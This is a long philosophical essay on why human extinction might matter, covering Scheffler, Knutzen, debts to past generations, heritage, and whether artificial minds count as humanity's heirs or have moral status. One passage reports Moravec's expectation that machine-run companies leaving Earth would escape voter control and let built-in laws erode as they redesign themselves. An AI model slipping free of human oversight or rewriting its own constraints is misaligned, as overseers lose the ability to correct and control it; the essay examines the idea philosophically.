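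Mark Johnston, who reviewed *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, compared this view of value to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. If each generation's activities have value only if the next generation's do, then the last generation's activities have none, so neither do those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours.

However, this regress works only if the value of each generation's activities depends entirely on the next generation's. Suppose instead that a generation's activities have 40 units of value whatever happens later, plus half the value of the next generation's activities. The last generation's activities are then worth 40, those of the generation before it 60, and those of the one before that 70. The value for earlier generations approaches 80, so only the last few generations lose much, and a distant extinction gives Alvy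 little reason to skip his homework. Partial dependence also fits Scheffler's view that friendship and relief from pain would still matter if humanity were about to end.

But on these figures, all the generations after the sixth from now together add less than one unit to the value of our activities. If people wanted successors only for the value those successors add to the lives of the living, they would have little reason to care whether humanity lasted two centuries or two million years.

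### A condition or an ultimate value

The conjecture is open to the same objection as Tough's argument, that other goods also depend on oxygen, which nobody counts among the ultimate values. Scheffler anticipates this and replies that people would see the end of humanity as a reason why other things mattered less, whereas a lack of oxygen would only cause them to stop caring. This distinguishes posterity from oxygen, but the same is true of a comedian's audience. An empty theatre is a reason not to tell jokes, yet nobody concludes that having an audience is good for its own sake.

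Scheffler also says that the continuation of human life matters to people "in its own right". If so, people value it for its own sake, but that does not show that it has final value. In the 3:16 AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, he said he had tried to explain what it is to value something, not what value is. In the lectures, he also mentions the view that human existence has so much impersonal value that any outcome with it is better than every outcome without it. He does not find this view very plausible, so his argument does not support the claim that survival outranks everything else.

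Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival and that of everyone they love. Everyone now alive will soon be dead, and people don't regard this as a catastrophe, but they would regard universal infertility as one. Hiller argues that this comparison is fallacious, because everyone alive in the infertile world is also going to die. To test Scheffler's conclusion, we would need to know how people would feel if they lived on indefinitely but there were no later generations.

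| | Later generations | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| People now alive die as usual | 10,000 | 100 |

*Hiller's illustrative figures for how much people value each outcome.*

On these figures, losing indefinite life reduces value by 1,000 when there will be later generations, and then losing the later generations reduces it by another 9,900. But each may largely make up for the absence of the other. Hiller compares them to apples and oranges for someone crossing a desert without water, who needs at least one of the fruits. If the missing figure were 10,500, people would value living on more than having successors. He suspects many people would choose to live on, though he calls this an armchair conjecture.

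Hiller's objection undermines the comparison, but actual people cannot live indefinitely, so they may still depend on posterity as the conjecture implies. Scheffler also offers a more direct choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but mainly because he thinks a solitary life would have almost no value. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a variant in which you would live to old age and humanity would die out when you did. Someone who would still choose to die sooner is not just avoiding loneliness, but she might be trying to save the people who would otherwise die with her. In a better test of whether she values posterity for its own sake, everyone else would also live out a normal life before humanity died out.

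### Four kinds of reasons

Scheffler's *Why worry about future generations?* (2018) develops the argument into an account of people's reasons for caring about posterity. According to a review by Hilary Greaves, Scheffler objects that the broadly utilitarian account misleadingly treats these reasons as matters of moral duty and traces the motive for acting on them to sympathy. He adds four other kinds of reason.

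- Reasons of interest: people want to lead lives full of worthwhile activity, and this depends on their having successors.
- Reasons of love: people who love humanity want it to survive and flourish.
- Reasons of valuation: people who value a language, a science or a religious practice want it to last, so they need others to carry it on.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later generations depend on us for their existence and their circumstances, and we depend on them for the point of much of what we do.

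Reasons of interest concern what successors do for the living. Trisel thinks it self-serving to want people to exist just so that we can help or influence them, and wanting them to exist so that our own lives have a point seems open to the same criticism. Someone with reasons of valuation can value music for its own sake and future musicians for keeping it alive. Reasons of love come closest to Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. But love is partial, so it gives no reason to a stranger from another galaxy who does not share it.

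All four kinds depend on attachments that people already have, and some people seem to lack them. Trisel quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who responded to a comparison of the Earth's history with a flight around the world by saying he did not care whether humanity stayed on the plane for another eight feet or another three times around. Scheffler also allows a role for beneficence, which could give Thurow a reason to care, but this again raises the question of whether added lives make the world better.

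If later generations give the work of earlier ones some of its point, the benefit is reciprocal. This answers an old complaint, which Dasgupta cites from Alexander Herzen and Immanuel Kant, that earlier generations work for the benefit of later ones and get nothing back. Such reciprocity does not require each generation to be larger than the last. A language, for example, needs speakers in every generation but can survive without gaining more of them.

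### Which successors would do

People can care about the survival of successors who neither share their values nor appreciate them. Scheffler thinks most people hope that later generations will share their most important values, but would want humanity to survive even though its values will change in ways they cannot foresee and might dislike. Trisel imagines later people who despise our art and philosophy, destroy it all and claim to have invented our medicines themselves. He suspects that we would stop caring how long such people lasted, and concludes that we mainly want appreciation. That conclusion seems too quick, because a mother may be deeply hurt when her daughter denies owing her anything and still want the daughter to live.

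Scheffler also considers what would happen if humans died out just as a new species of nonhuman persons appeared on Earth. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as the survival of our own species. One reason he gives is that people want a personal connection to the future. They like to think of it as a party they had to leave early, where they would still feel at home if they could return. In the 2018 book, he says that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) replies that we would and should care about our successors for much the same reasons even if their causal connection to us were very unfamiliar.

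Seana Shiffrin's comment on the lectures may support a wider choice of successors. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks the dismay is more about losing the human practice of valuing things than about losing particular valuable projects. If so, successors with quite different projects might be enough. But if the practice must be human, another species could not continue it.

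Machines are a harder case. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, asks how far our successors could depart from humanity and still console us, and notes that caregiver robots do not satisfy Scheffler. But Scheffler introduces those robots only to keep the last people comfortable, and does not ask whether they could carry on art or science. Trisel rejects machines as an audience because, if we program them to clap after reciting our writings, we are only applauding ourselves. That objection does not rule out artificial heirs who could form their own opinions and might dislike what they read.

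Different projects would require different successors. Cancer research would help only successors who can get cancer, while a mathematician with an unfinished proof needs only someone who can understand it. Someone who wants her grandmother's songs sung at weddings needs successors who still hold weddings. A person who loves humanity itself might not accept any substitute for it.

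## Heritage, unfinished projects and debts to the past

Someone who wants there to be future musicians so that music will survive values music for its own sake. If she is right to do so, heritage has final value, apart from the welfare of the people who receive it. One argument for this is that some of what we have inherited is unfinished and worth finishing. Another is that the dead made sacrifices to pass it on to us, and we would wrong them by letting it be lost.

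The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied in 1978 that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them. He still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because the story had been exciting and some of humanity's long-term endeavours weren't complete. Bennett treated this as a personal preference that need not persuade anyone else. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) looks for a reason behind this preference that others could accept.

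### What humanity has left to finish

Knutzen separates progress-value, the value of completing a project or getting nearer to its goal, from perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going. Science has a goal that people can get nearer to, the systematic comprehension of nature, but art doesn't seem to have one. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the painted cave at Lascaux, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." It makes sense to want people to keep painting, but not to want them to complete painting as a whole. Someone who wants humanity to last for the sake of art therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on progress-value.

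The project must already be under way, so the view does not imply that more achievements are always better. The project's goal must also be worth reaching on independent grounds, since a climber has no reason to reach the top merely because she has started.

Knutzen counts moral goals, such as a just global community, among humanity's business, but he denies that they are reasons for humanity to continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but if there were no people, nobody would be hungry. By contrast, somebody has to exist to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. This argument seems incomplete, because a just society, unlike the mere absence of injustice, also requires people. People have worked for centuries towards a world without slavery or caste, and someone might think that getting there would be as fine an achievement as a complete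 physics.

### A loss apart from welfare

Suppose humanity can have one of two futures, each with 10 billion people in every century at an average welfare of 80. The first lasts a hundred centuries, but nobody learns anything important that we don't already know. The second lasts fifty centuries, and people find a unified theory of physical forces and learn how common intelligent life is. The first future has twice as many lives and twice the total welfare. Knutzen uses cases like this to argue that the second is more meaningful, and that this gives us some reason to choose it. He does not say how strong the reason is, and he allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it.

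The comparison is hard to imagine accurately because, on many accounts of welfare, understanding the universe makes a life go better, so the discovery would itself raise the discoverers' welfare. For the average to stay at 80, something else in that future has to be worse, and people who prefer that future may have forgotten to account for that loss. A cleaner version gives the discovery to a single physicist just before the end. Any welfare she gains is tiny compared with that of 500 billion people, so anyone who still thinks her success matters a great deal values something besides welfare. Fewer people may think it matters that much in this version.

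Knutzen himself raises another worry. If people held up lights in a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody would ever see it, and they got nothing out of it, the exercise would be pointless. A long history of discoveries that made nobody better off might be equally pointless. He replies that science pursues something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part, and that insisting on a gain in welfare assumes the view he rejects. The reply is good, but some of its force comes from the fact that scientists understand what they find, whereas nobody ever sees the pattern of lights.

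### Whose business it is

Humanity has never collectively agreed on any projects. For much of its history, science belonged to privileged classes in a limited range of cultures, who sometimes harmed others in pursuing it. Knutzen answers that "humanity's business" is only a placeholder for whatever human projects are of the right kind. A project's failure can be a loss even if most people had no part in it, and openness to all is at least an ideal of science. How to choose between valuable projects that conflict is a separate question of justice.

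He also doesn't need to assume that humanity has interests, or any value beyond that of its members. A relay runner can want her team to win without thinking that the team matters apart from the runners. If the race lasted several lifetimes, runners who died before the end would still share in the win.

These answers deal with the complaint about sharing, since people of another faith can think it a pity that a cathedral was left half-built. But they leave it unclear why it matters that the project is *unfinished*. If a complete physics is worth having, it was worth having before anyone began on it, and the extinction of our ancestors 50,000 years ago would have prevented it just as surely. Knutzen has to show that breaking off something already begun is a further loss. That sounds like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on because of the effort one has already put in. He could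 reply that he cares about the shape of the story, not the past effort, since we regret an unfinished novel in a way that we don't regret an unwritten one. Even so, most of the loss seems to lie in the missing physics.

### When the work is done

On this view, there would be "no disvalue in extinction" if humanity ever had no worthwhile goals left to complete. Knutzen accepts this result because he offers the view as one of several explanations of why extinction would be bad. Humanity may never reach that point, since people may take on new projects and nobody knows how far human minds can get in understanding nature. Scheffler's account, on which people want what they already value to survive, has no such end point.

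Progress-value supports growth in attainments, but it supports growth in numbers only where more people would speed up the work or make it more likely to succeed. It doesn't clearly favour a longer history either. A hundred billion people living in one century might discover as much as ten billion in each of ten centuries, unless some discoveries can only be made after others.

### Burke's partnership

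Edmund Burke also thought that some human purposes take longer than a lifetime. His 1790 attack on the French Revolution described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because its ends "cannot be obtained in many generations". Thomas Paine replied a year later by asking what obligation could exist between two "nonentities", one out of existence and the other not yet in it. Thomas Jefferson compared generations to separate nations, and argued that each may bind itself but not its successors. He also held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it but must not spoil it for those who come next.

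*A Partnership for the Ages* (Dees, 2023) defends a moderate version of Burke's idea. Doctors who share a practice will dissolve it once it stops serving their purposes, but a married couple also has an interest in the marriage itself continuing. Dees thinks that society is more like the marriage, but that no generation may ask another to do what it would not do itself.

The partnership he describes is national, and he says that Americans do not belong to the same society as the native populations of 1450. It therefore gives humanity no direct reason to continue. If every nation merged into one and forgot its past, all these partnerships might end without any loss of life. The last generation in the opening case also doesn't let down any unborn partners, since there will never be any, so only the dead could have a complaint against it.

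### Can the dead be wronged?

Scarre writes in *Do We Have Moral Duties to Past People?* that if death is the end of the self, it is hard to explain how we can have obligations to people who no longer exist, though we ordinarily assume that we do. In one of Dees's examples, a grandmother asks her family to bury her beside her husband of 55 years, but they put her in her birth family's crypt. In another, Adam Smith fails to publish David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* after Hume's death. Dees thinks both the grandmother and Hume are harmed, because people have interests that extend beyond their lifetimes.

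Someone who thinks only experiences can be good or bad for people will reject these examples. And even if we can wrong the dead over a grave or a book, it doesn't follow that they had an interest in humanity continuing indefinitely.

Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that past people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity have a claim on us. In their main example, a stranger called Michael gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. They hold that when someone makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will enable you to achieve a greater good, you wrong her if you fail to promote that good. On this view, a unanimous decision to end humanity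 would wrong our forebears by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

If the argument works, the contented last generation does wrong somebody. The argument is aimed at people who think an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and it does not require any complaint from people who never exist.

### A gift nobody asked for

Jeff presumably agreed to the transplant, but later generations never agreed to anything. Finneron-Burns (2021) disputes the argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*. In one of her examples, a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on their kitchen. Finneron-Burns denies that they betray any trust, since they never made an agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray the woman's trust but may be justified in doing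 so. They argue that she trusted her neighbours to respond to the reasons her sacrifice created, not to obey her wishes, and that giving up the kitchen may be too much to ask.

On this account, people can give strangers reasons to act simply by sacrificing enough for them. Kaczmarek and Beard suspect that this can happen even when the sacrifice is greater than any good it could achieve. But if a man sells his house to buy you a concert piano, you have a reason to thank him but hardly any reason to practise. People should be grateful for a gift they didn't request, but they can be grateful without making the most of it.

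Kaczmarek and Beard hold that the duty cannot require a greater sacrifice than the benefactor accepted, and that it should broadly fit our own long-term interests and idea of a good life. These limits matter in the opening case, where repaying the dead would mean raising children one does not want.

They also hold that it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile, however worthwhile it already is. Suppose a soldier gives up fifty years of life to save a thousand villagers, who each live fifty years longer as a result. Together they gain a thousand times what he lost. If every later generation makes his death more worthwhile, he has some complaint whenever the line of generations ends, even after a million years. The complaint may be very faint by then, but people can never settle the debt in the way they can finish a project.

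Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from coming into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed Soviet military orders during a false alarm, although many of us would never have been born after a nuclear war. They add that future people's good lives need not give us reasons directly, because those lives matter here only by making past sacrifices more worthwhile. But if added lives are neutral, it is hard to see how more of them could make the soldier's death more worthwhile. The debt has to be to carry on something good, and someone who is neutral about added lives would have to find that good elsewhere, perhaps in the science and art that the soldier's sacrifice protected. Knutzen thinks such projects are worth completing, but is sceptical about debts to the past and does not rely on them.

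### Traditions that deserve to end

*Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999) quotes the political philosopher David Miller, who says that because our forebears "toiled and spilt their blood" for the nation, we inherit an obligation to continue their work. Confederate soldiers also spilt their blood, in a war to preserve slavery. Dees, whose ancestor Thomas Jones was a wheelwright in the 35th Texas Cavalry, thinks he has no reason to carry on any tradition Jones might have passed down. Sacrifice for an unworthy cause therefore creates no debt to continue it. The Confederates believed their cause was noble, and we may be just as mistaken about ours, so our descendants should not have to continue a cause just because we died for it.

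Dees thinks later generations should respect sound traditions but need not follow them. Respecting a tradition means taking it into account and giving it up only after weighing what will be lost. Our descendants should likewise make sure a project such as space exploration has failed before they abandon it, but they should not continue it just because it was ours.

By this standard, the last generation might do something wrong even though each of its members has the right to remain childless. They decide one by one, so nobody may ever consider what will disappear if none of them has children. If they considered it together and still preferred not to have children, they would have done what Dees asks.

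### Who has to keep it

Suppose the last people complete an archive of every book, recording, proof and recipe, with instructions for pronouncing every language. It will last as long as the Earth does, but nobody will ever open it. In a second version, artificial minds find the archive and understand all of it. In a third, humanity thrives and there is no archive, but an accident has destroyed all records and memories of what came before.

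| Case | If heritage has value alone | If someone must appreciate it | If it must go on as a practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the archive | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Artificial minds understand the archive | Survives | Survives | Survives if they take up the practices |
| Humanity thrives but has forgotten everything | Lost | Lost | Lost, though new practices begin |

*Whether the value of heritage survives, depending on what that value requires.*

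We can judge the unread archive by comparing it with an equally durable vault of blank paper on an equally empty Earth. Benn thought it would be regrettable if great art were destroyed just before the end, and some people will feel the same about the archive. They may be hoping for a reader, which the case rules out. They may also feel that destroying the archive would undo what Bach achieved. Kahane, in *The Significance of the Past*, argues that past goods and evils still count towards how good or bad the world is overall. If so, burning the last score takes nothing away from Bach's achievement. It only prevents people from responding to it, and here nobody was going to. Even if the archive is better than blank paper, the difference seems too small for heritage alone to count among the ultimate values.

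Readers must also respond in the right way. Kahane thinks knowledge of the past has little value if it is completely cut off from evaluation. He thinks it would be better to lose the last record of an atrocity than to preserve it only as entertainment for sadists. A program that merely indexed the archive would therefore add nothing. But if the artificial minds could be moved by a requiem and horrified by a massacre, it is hard to see what human readers would add for the sake of the works themselves.

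Other kinds of heritage survive only if people take part in them. Someone can understand the laws of cricket perfectly without keeping the game going. In science, though, understanding is enough to carry on the work. Knutzen writes about human successors, but the goal he describes is to comprehend nature, which any capable mind could do.

The people who have forgotten everything lead good lives and will write new songs. To see whether they lack anything, we can compare them with people who give up the past on purpose. In a case of Kahane's, benevolent aliens offer us knowledge and technology that would solve our most pressing problems if we close the museums and history departments and send the archives to landfill. Kahane is appalled by the idea of accepting. He compares indifference to history to carrying on as normal while someone screams in the next room, just because we can't get in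 to help.

However, accepting the offer would be a deliberate act of disrespect, while the victims of the accident have disrespected nobody. Their world still seems to lack something, since nobody in it can admire or mourn anyone who lived before the accident. On Knutzen's view, part of the loss is temporary, since the survivors may eventually arrive at the same physics. But those who worked on it before the accident would have no share in that achievement, because nobody continued their work.

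Far less would be lost if people forgot only where things came from, but still spoke the old languages, baked the old bread and sang the old songs, believing them to be their own. Much of what we inherit is already like this, since nobody knows who first baked bread. A practice can therefore survive without anyone appreciating it as heritage, while a poem needs readers but not new poets. Both need people to carry them on, but not necessarily many. Kahane thinks we respond to most of the past collectively, with historians doing much of this on everyone else's behalf, so concern for heritage gives little support to growth in numbers.

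Even if heritage has value only when someone appreciates it, that value may also depend on whether the past they appreciate is real. Suppose a machine had generated everything in the archive at random, and the artificial minds enjoyed it just as much and believed that people had made it. They would admire composers who never lived and grieve over wars that never happened. Anyone who thinks this is worse than reading the real archive values the readers' connection to the past as well as their experience. Together, the experience and the connection form a whole of the kind Moore described, worth more than the sum of its parts.

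It is less clear that the connection has final value. Kahane says that the value of knowing about the past largely derives from the value of what happened in it, and Tucker would reply that derived value isn't final. A defender could appeal to Thomas Hurka's account, on which it is good in itself to love what is good and hate what is bad. But Hurka thinks such attitudes have only negligible value when they concern the distant past. If he is right, admiring Bach may be good for its own sake but still have almost no value compared with a hospital.

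## Whether created minds count as descendants

If artificial minds read humanity's archive and grieved over its wars, we could ask whether they matter for their own sake and whether their existence continues something that was valuable about humanity. People who call such minds our children tend to answer both questions at once, but the answers can differ.

If an heir is a being whose existence continues something valuable about humanity, a mind can have moral status without being an heir. Suppose an engineer builds a machine with the inner life of a cow. If it can suffer, it matters for its own sake, but few people would say that it carries on human civilisation. Something can also carry on human work without having moral status, as a charitable trust does when it continues its founder's work for centuries.

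### What gives a mind moral status

Most philosophical work on artificial minds starts from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) supports this starting point by arguing that suffering is against the interests of any being that can experience it, and that we owe it to such beings to reduce it where we can. Consciousness is broader than sentience, because a mind could perhaps have experiences that feel neither good nor bad. But many conscious minds that act would probably be sentient too, since acting tends to involve evaluating what one does.

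*Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that people who expect AI systems to have moral status and people who doubt it largely share this starting point. It argues that personhood is more likely than sentience to be what matters about these systems, and that we owe persons more than we would owe them for sentience alone. For example, we owe it to a pig not to hurt it, but we owe it to a person not to hurt her, deceive her, or run her life. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown adds that agency includes the means by which a being carries out its choices, so its body, or lack of one, affects what it can want and what we owe it.

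Other philosophers base moral status on relationships. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys their work, including David Gunkel's argument that the search for qualifying properties has failed and Mark Coeckelbergh's view that moral status grows through social practices. It also covers Moosavi's more sceptical argument that machine learning does not bring AI any closer to having "a good of one's own". On relational accounts, moral status and inheritance both depend on relationships, but on different ones. A dog that has lived with a family for ten years may have a claim on them because of that relationship without being their heir.

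The best-known argument for the rights of artificial minds does not require choosing between these accounts. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) consider "human-grade" AI, which would reason as well as people do and have a similar capacity for joy and suffering. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect, so they deserve similar consideration.

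Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. To support this, they imagine a surgeon replacing a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that supports her mind in exactly the same way and leaves her relationships unchanged. She keeps all her rights. If surgeons could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, the result would be a wholly artificial being with the rights of a human. Anyone who thinks consciousness would fade as the parts were replaced will reject this argument, but Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that even John Searle, a famous critic of the idea that running a program is enough for understanding, saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand a language.

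Their conclusion is hard to reject because it requires only that one such AI be possible, not that anyone will ever build one. Its standard is likeness to humans, so it applies most clearly to the minds that would make the best heirs. This may be one reason people treat the two questions as one.

### What makers owe to the minds they make

Schwitzgebel and Garza also consider a robot with a human-grade mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner wants to switch it off and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot objects. The owner replies that it owes him its whole existence, which has been good, and that he would never have built it if he had known he would have to pay forever.

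They answer with the case of Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. His parents then decide they would rather buy a boat, and since they can't easily find anyone else to look after him, they kill him painlessly. Their excuse, like the robot owner's, is that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. This excuse is plainly worthless, and if the robot's mind is like the boy's, the owner's excuse is worthless too.

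On this view, making a mind increases what one owes it. Makers are responsible for the mind's existence and often for its character, and they might be able to set its ordinary level of happiness. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare makers to parents, or to gods if the mind lives in a simulated world that its makers control. In his *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), Schwitzgebel calls this obligation a "special quasi-parental duty of care". MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) introduces the idea by asking whether you would save your own son or a stranger from drowning, and then what you would do if one of the children were a thinking, feeling robot.

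The comparison with parents is persuasive, but parents' demanding duties to their children are not a reason to have children. Someone neutral about making happy people can therefore accept everything Schwitzgebel and Garza say about makers and still see nothing good in making minds. Makers' duties also don't depend on whether the minds they make inherit anything from them. Someone who buys an AI, or adopts one from a previous caretaker, takes on similar duties without having made it. And a maker would owe the cow-like machine whatever its capacity for suffering requires, even though it inherits nothing.

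Designers could try to escape these duties by building minds that want to serve. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) expected "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because designers can build a robot to enjoy the role. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that an AI with the moral status of a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They are especially worried about minds created with a desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Parents who raised a daughter to enjoy servitude would wrong her even if she never complained. But makers who leave a mind free to explore other values accept that it may not care about anything they hoped to pass on.

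### The argument from descent

Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he pointed out that our remote ancestors depended almost entirely on their genes, whereas we also depend on a huge amount of cultural information stored in brains, libraries and computers. He expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, so that culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without humans or their genes.

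The Futurist (1999) quotes Moravec's description of machines that will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". A description of his book *Robot* (1999) adds that we will want these machines to outdistance us because they are our children. In Elon University's *Superhumanism*, Moravec says that robots will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. One difference is that the children who outlive their parents are still human.

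The economist Robin Hanson developed the idea in 2023, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and thinks that people who fear them as if they were invading aliens are making an evolutionary mistake. In outline:

1. AIs get many of their tendencies and values from us.
2. Whatever gets its tendencies and values from us in this way is our descendant.
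3. We should favour our descendants, even those who differ greatly from us.
4. So we should favour AIs, even if they are strange.

### What the machines would inherit

Hanson expects people to give AIs tendencies to express and value awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty, because they want AIs to share their world. He expects AIs to pass on these tendencies when they help build better AIs.

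A machine could take over some of these more easily than others. A program needs no feelings to take part in a stock market. A machine could also learn to laugh at the right moments without finding anything funny, but it would have inherited only our behaviour, not our sense of humour. To inherit love, it would have to love something, which presumably requires consciousness. So Hanson's claim is plausible for behaviour but much less certain for values.

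Even if machines began with our values, they might not keep them. Moravec's 1994 essay describes companies run entirely by machines, with human law built into their characters. Once these companies leave Earth and its voters can no longer control them, he expects the built-in laws to matter less as the machines redesign themselves. He thinks they would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of general principles, which would serve as both their DNA and their moral code, but that Darwinian selection would gradually change this too. He is hopeful about the outcome because a reputation for decency is useful to anyone who lives for a very long time. That is a reason to expect machines to treat others well, but decency would then survive because it is useful, and machines might develop it without our help.

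### Descendants on which lineage?

Hanson can call AIs our descendants because he defines "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that this muddles different kinds of inheritance. Machines may inherit our memes (units of culture such as tunes and habits) but won't inherit our DNA. A person who objects to the end of the human germ line is therefore not mistaken about evolution, because one lineage really is losing to another. The post adds that, by Hanson's standard, the gut bacteria we excrete would also be our descendants.

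The bacteria are a doubtful example, since they carry little of what makes us behave as we do, but the main objection is sound. An adopted daughter descends from her adoptive parents by upbringing and from her birth parents by blood, and this confuses nobody as long as people say which kind of descent they mean.

Cultural descent is a legitimate kind of descent, but it is very common. A violin teacher passes on her technique to hundreds of pupils, and everyone who reads this alphabet has inherited something from Roman schoolmasters. If all these people count as descendants, it is no longer obvious that we should favour our descendants. Favouring them sounds right because we think of sons and daughters, whom parents have usually also raised and loved. Hanson uses "descendants" in a very broad sense to include AIs, but then relies on our feelings about descendants in a much narrower sense,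 our children.

Moravec does not make this mistake, since he says openly that the genes lose. He cares about what a mind has learned, and regrets that much of it dies with the mind while the genes live on in relatives. Someone who agrees with him can drop the word "descendant" and say that culture is what is worth continuing. This is a claim about value, and it needs the kind of support that arguments about heritage try to provide.

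### Whom to favour, and over whom

Hanson's reason for favouring descendants is that natural selection favours instincts for doing so. This may explain why we have such instincts, but it doesn't settle whether they are justified. Without the appeal to selection, his claim rests on parents' partiality to their children, whom they often stand by even when the children are very unlike them.

Even if AIs count as our descendants, our human great-grandchildren do too, and they descend from us by blood as well as by upbringing. Favouring descendants over ourselves therefore gives AIs at most the same claim on us as later humans have.

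Hanson compares AIs, which he describes as descendants who will expand into the space of possible minds, to people who settle outer space. He imagines someone proposing that nobody should ever leave Earth, because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. Hanson thinks this is absurd, because before any space people exist, there can be no general evolutionary reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant. But the settlers in his example would have human bodies, feelings and upbringings, so we can welcome them without deciding which of these matters. He also allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space. If AIs are better suited than humans to the space of possible minds, this exception seems to cover everyone who expects to have human grandchildren.

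The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* responds to Hanson's accusation that people who fear AI are "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously, but argues that some differences are good reasons for fear. For example, if Bob, unlike his neighbours, likes killing people, they are right to keep their babies away from him.

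Hanson also argues that later humans will be stranger than we imagine. He thinks human values have changed mainly through competition and chance rather than reasoning, and will keep changing this way. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument, and supposes that human values would eventually drift so far that our descendants would make a world we would find worthless even if we fully understood it. It still wouldn't follow that we should be content with equally strange AIs. If we care whether the future is good, we would have reason to try harder to influence the values of later humans too.

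Carlsmith thinks it is a poor objection that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that we had not interfered. A better question is whether the Greeks themselves, if they thought it through, would be glad they had not forced their values on us. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would then have welcomed its abolition. But Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning was the main cause of such changes.

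Carlsmith feels uneasy about trying to control the values of those who come later, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem. He distinguishes influencing who will exist from interfering with someone who already does. If a boulder is about to hit a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, you have not brainwashed Sally. He adds that current methods of training AI are less like choosing between buttons and raise a more serious worry about brainwashing.

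This seems to me the right reply to Hanson, as long as it concerns which minds to make.

It is less convincing about minds that already exist. A mother may think her son's values are worthless and know she would never come to accept them, but he is still her son, and she may still owe him a great deal. Likewise, if we make minds whose values we deplore, we may have made a terrible mistake and still have duties to them.

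### Four conditions for being an heir

If descent in Hanson's broad sense is not enough, at least four other criteria could distinguish an heir from any other product of human activity. An heir might have to originate from us, share our values, be conscious, or have a mind continuous with a human mind, as memory and character connect a woman of seventy with the girl she was.

We can test these conditions on five cases. The first is an adopted child, considered as the heir of her adoptive parents. The second is a working software copy of someone's brain. The third is a kind alien whose planet has never had contact with ours. The fourth is a system that people built to count the grains of sand on every beach and that wants nothing else. The fifth is an unconscious system that preserves all of human culture, performs the music and keeps the languages in use.

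| Case | Originates from us | Shares our values | Is conscious | Continues a human mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted child | By upbringing | Largely | Yes | No |
| Emulated brain | Yes | Yes, at first | If emulations can be | Yes |
| Kind alien | No | Many of them | Yes | No |
| Sand counter | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| Unconscious keeper of culture | Yes | Only in its behaviour | No | No |

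*How five cases fare on four proposed conditions for being an heir.*

The adopted child shows that an heir need not continue anyone's mind, and no child remembers her parents' lives. Continuing a mind is a way for a person to survive, which is different from having successors. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. If uploading worked, the host might live on, but he would still have no children. In a world of uploads where nobody new ever came to exist, people would live indefinitely without later generations, which is the case Hiller left blank in his table.

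Coming from us is not enough to make something an heir. The sand counter comes from us as much as any machine could, and if it is conscious, it may have moral status and its makers may have duties to it. But it doesn't carry on anything that anyone valued about humanity.

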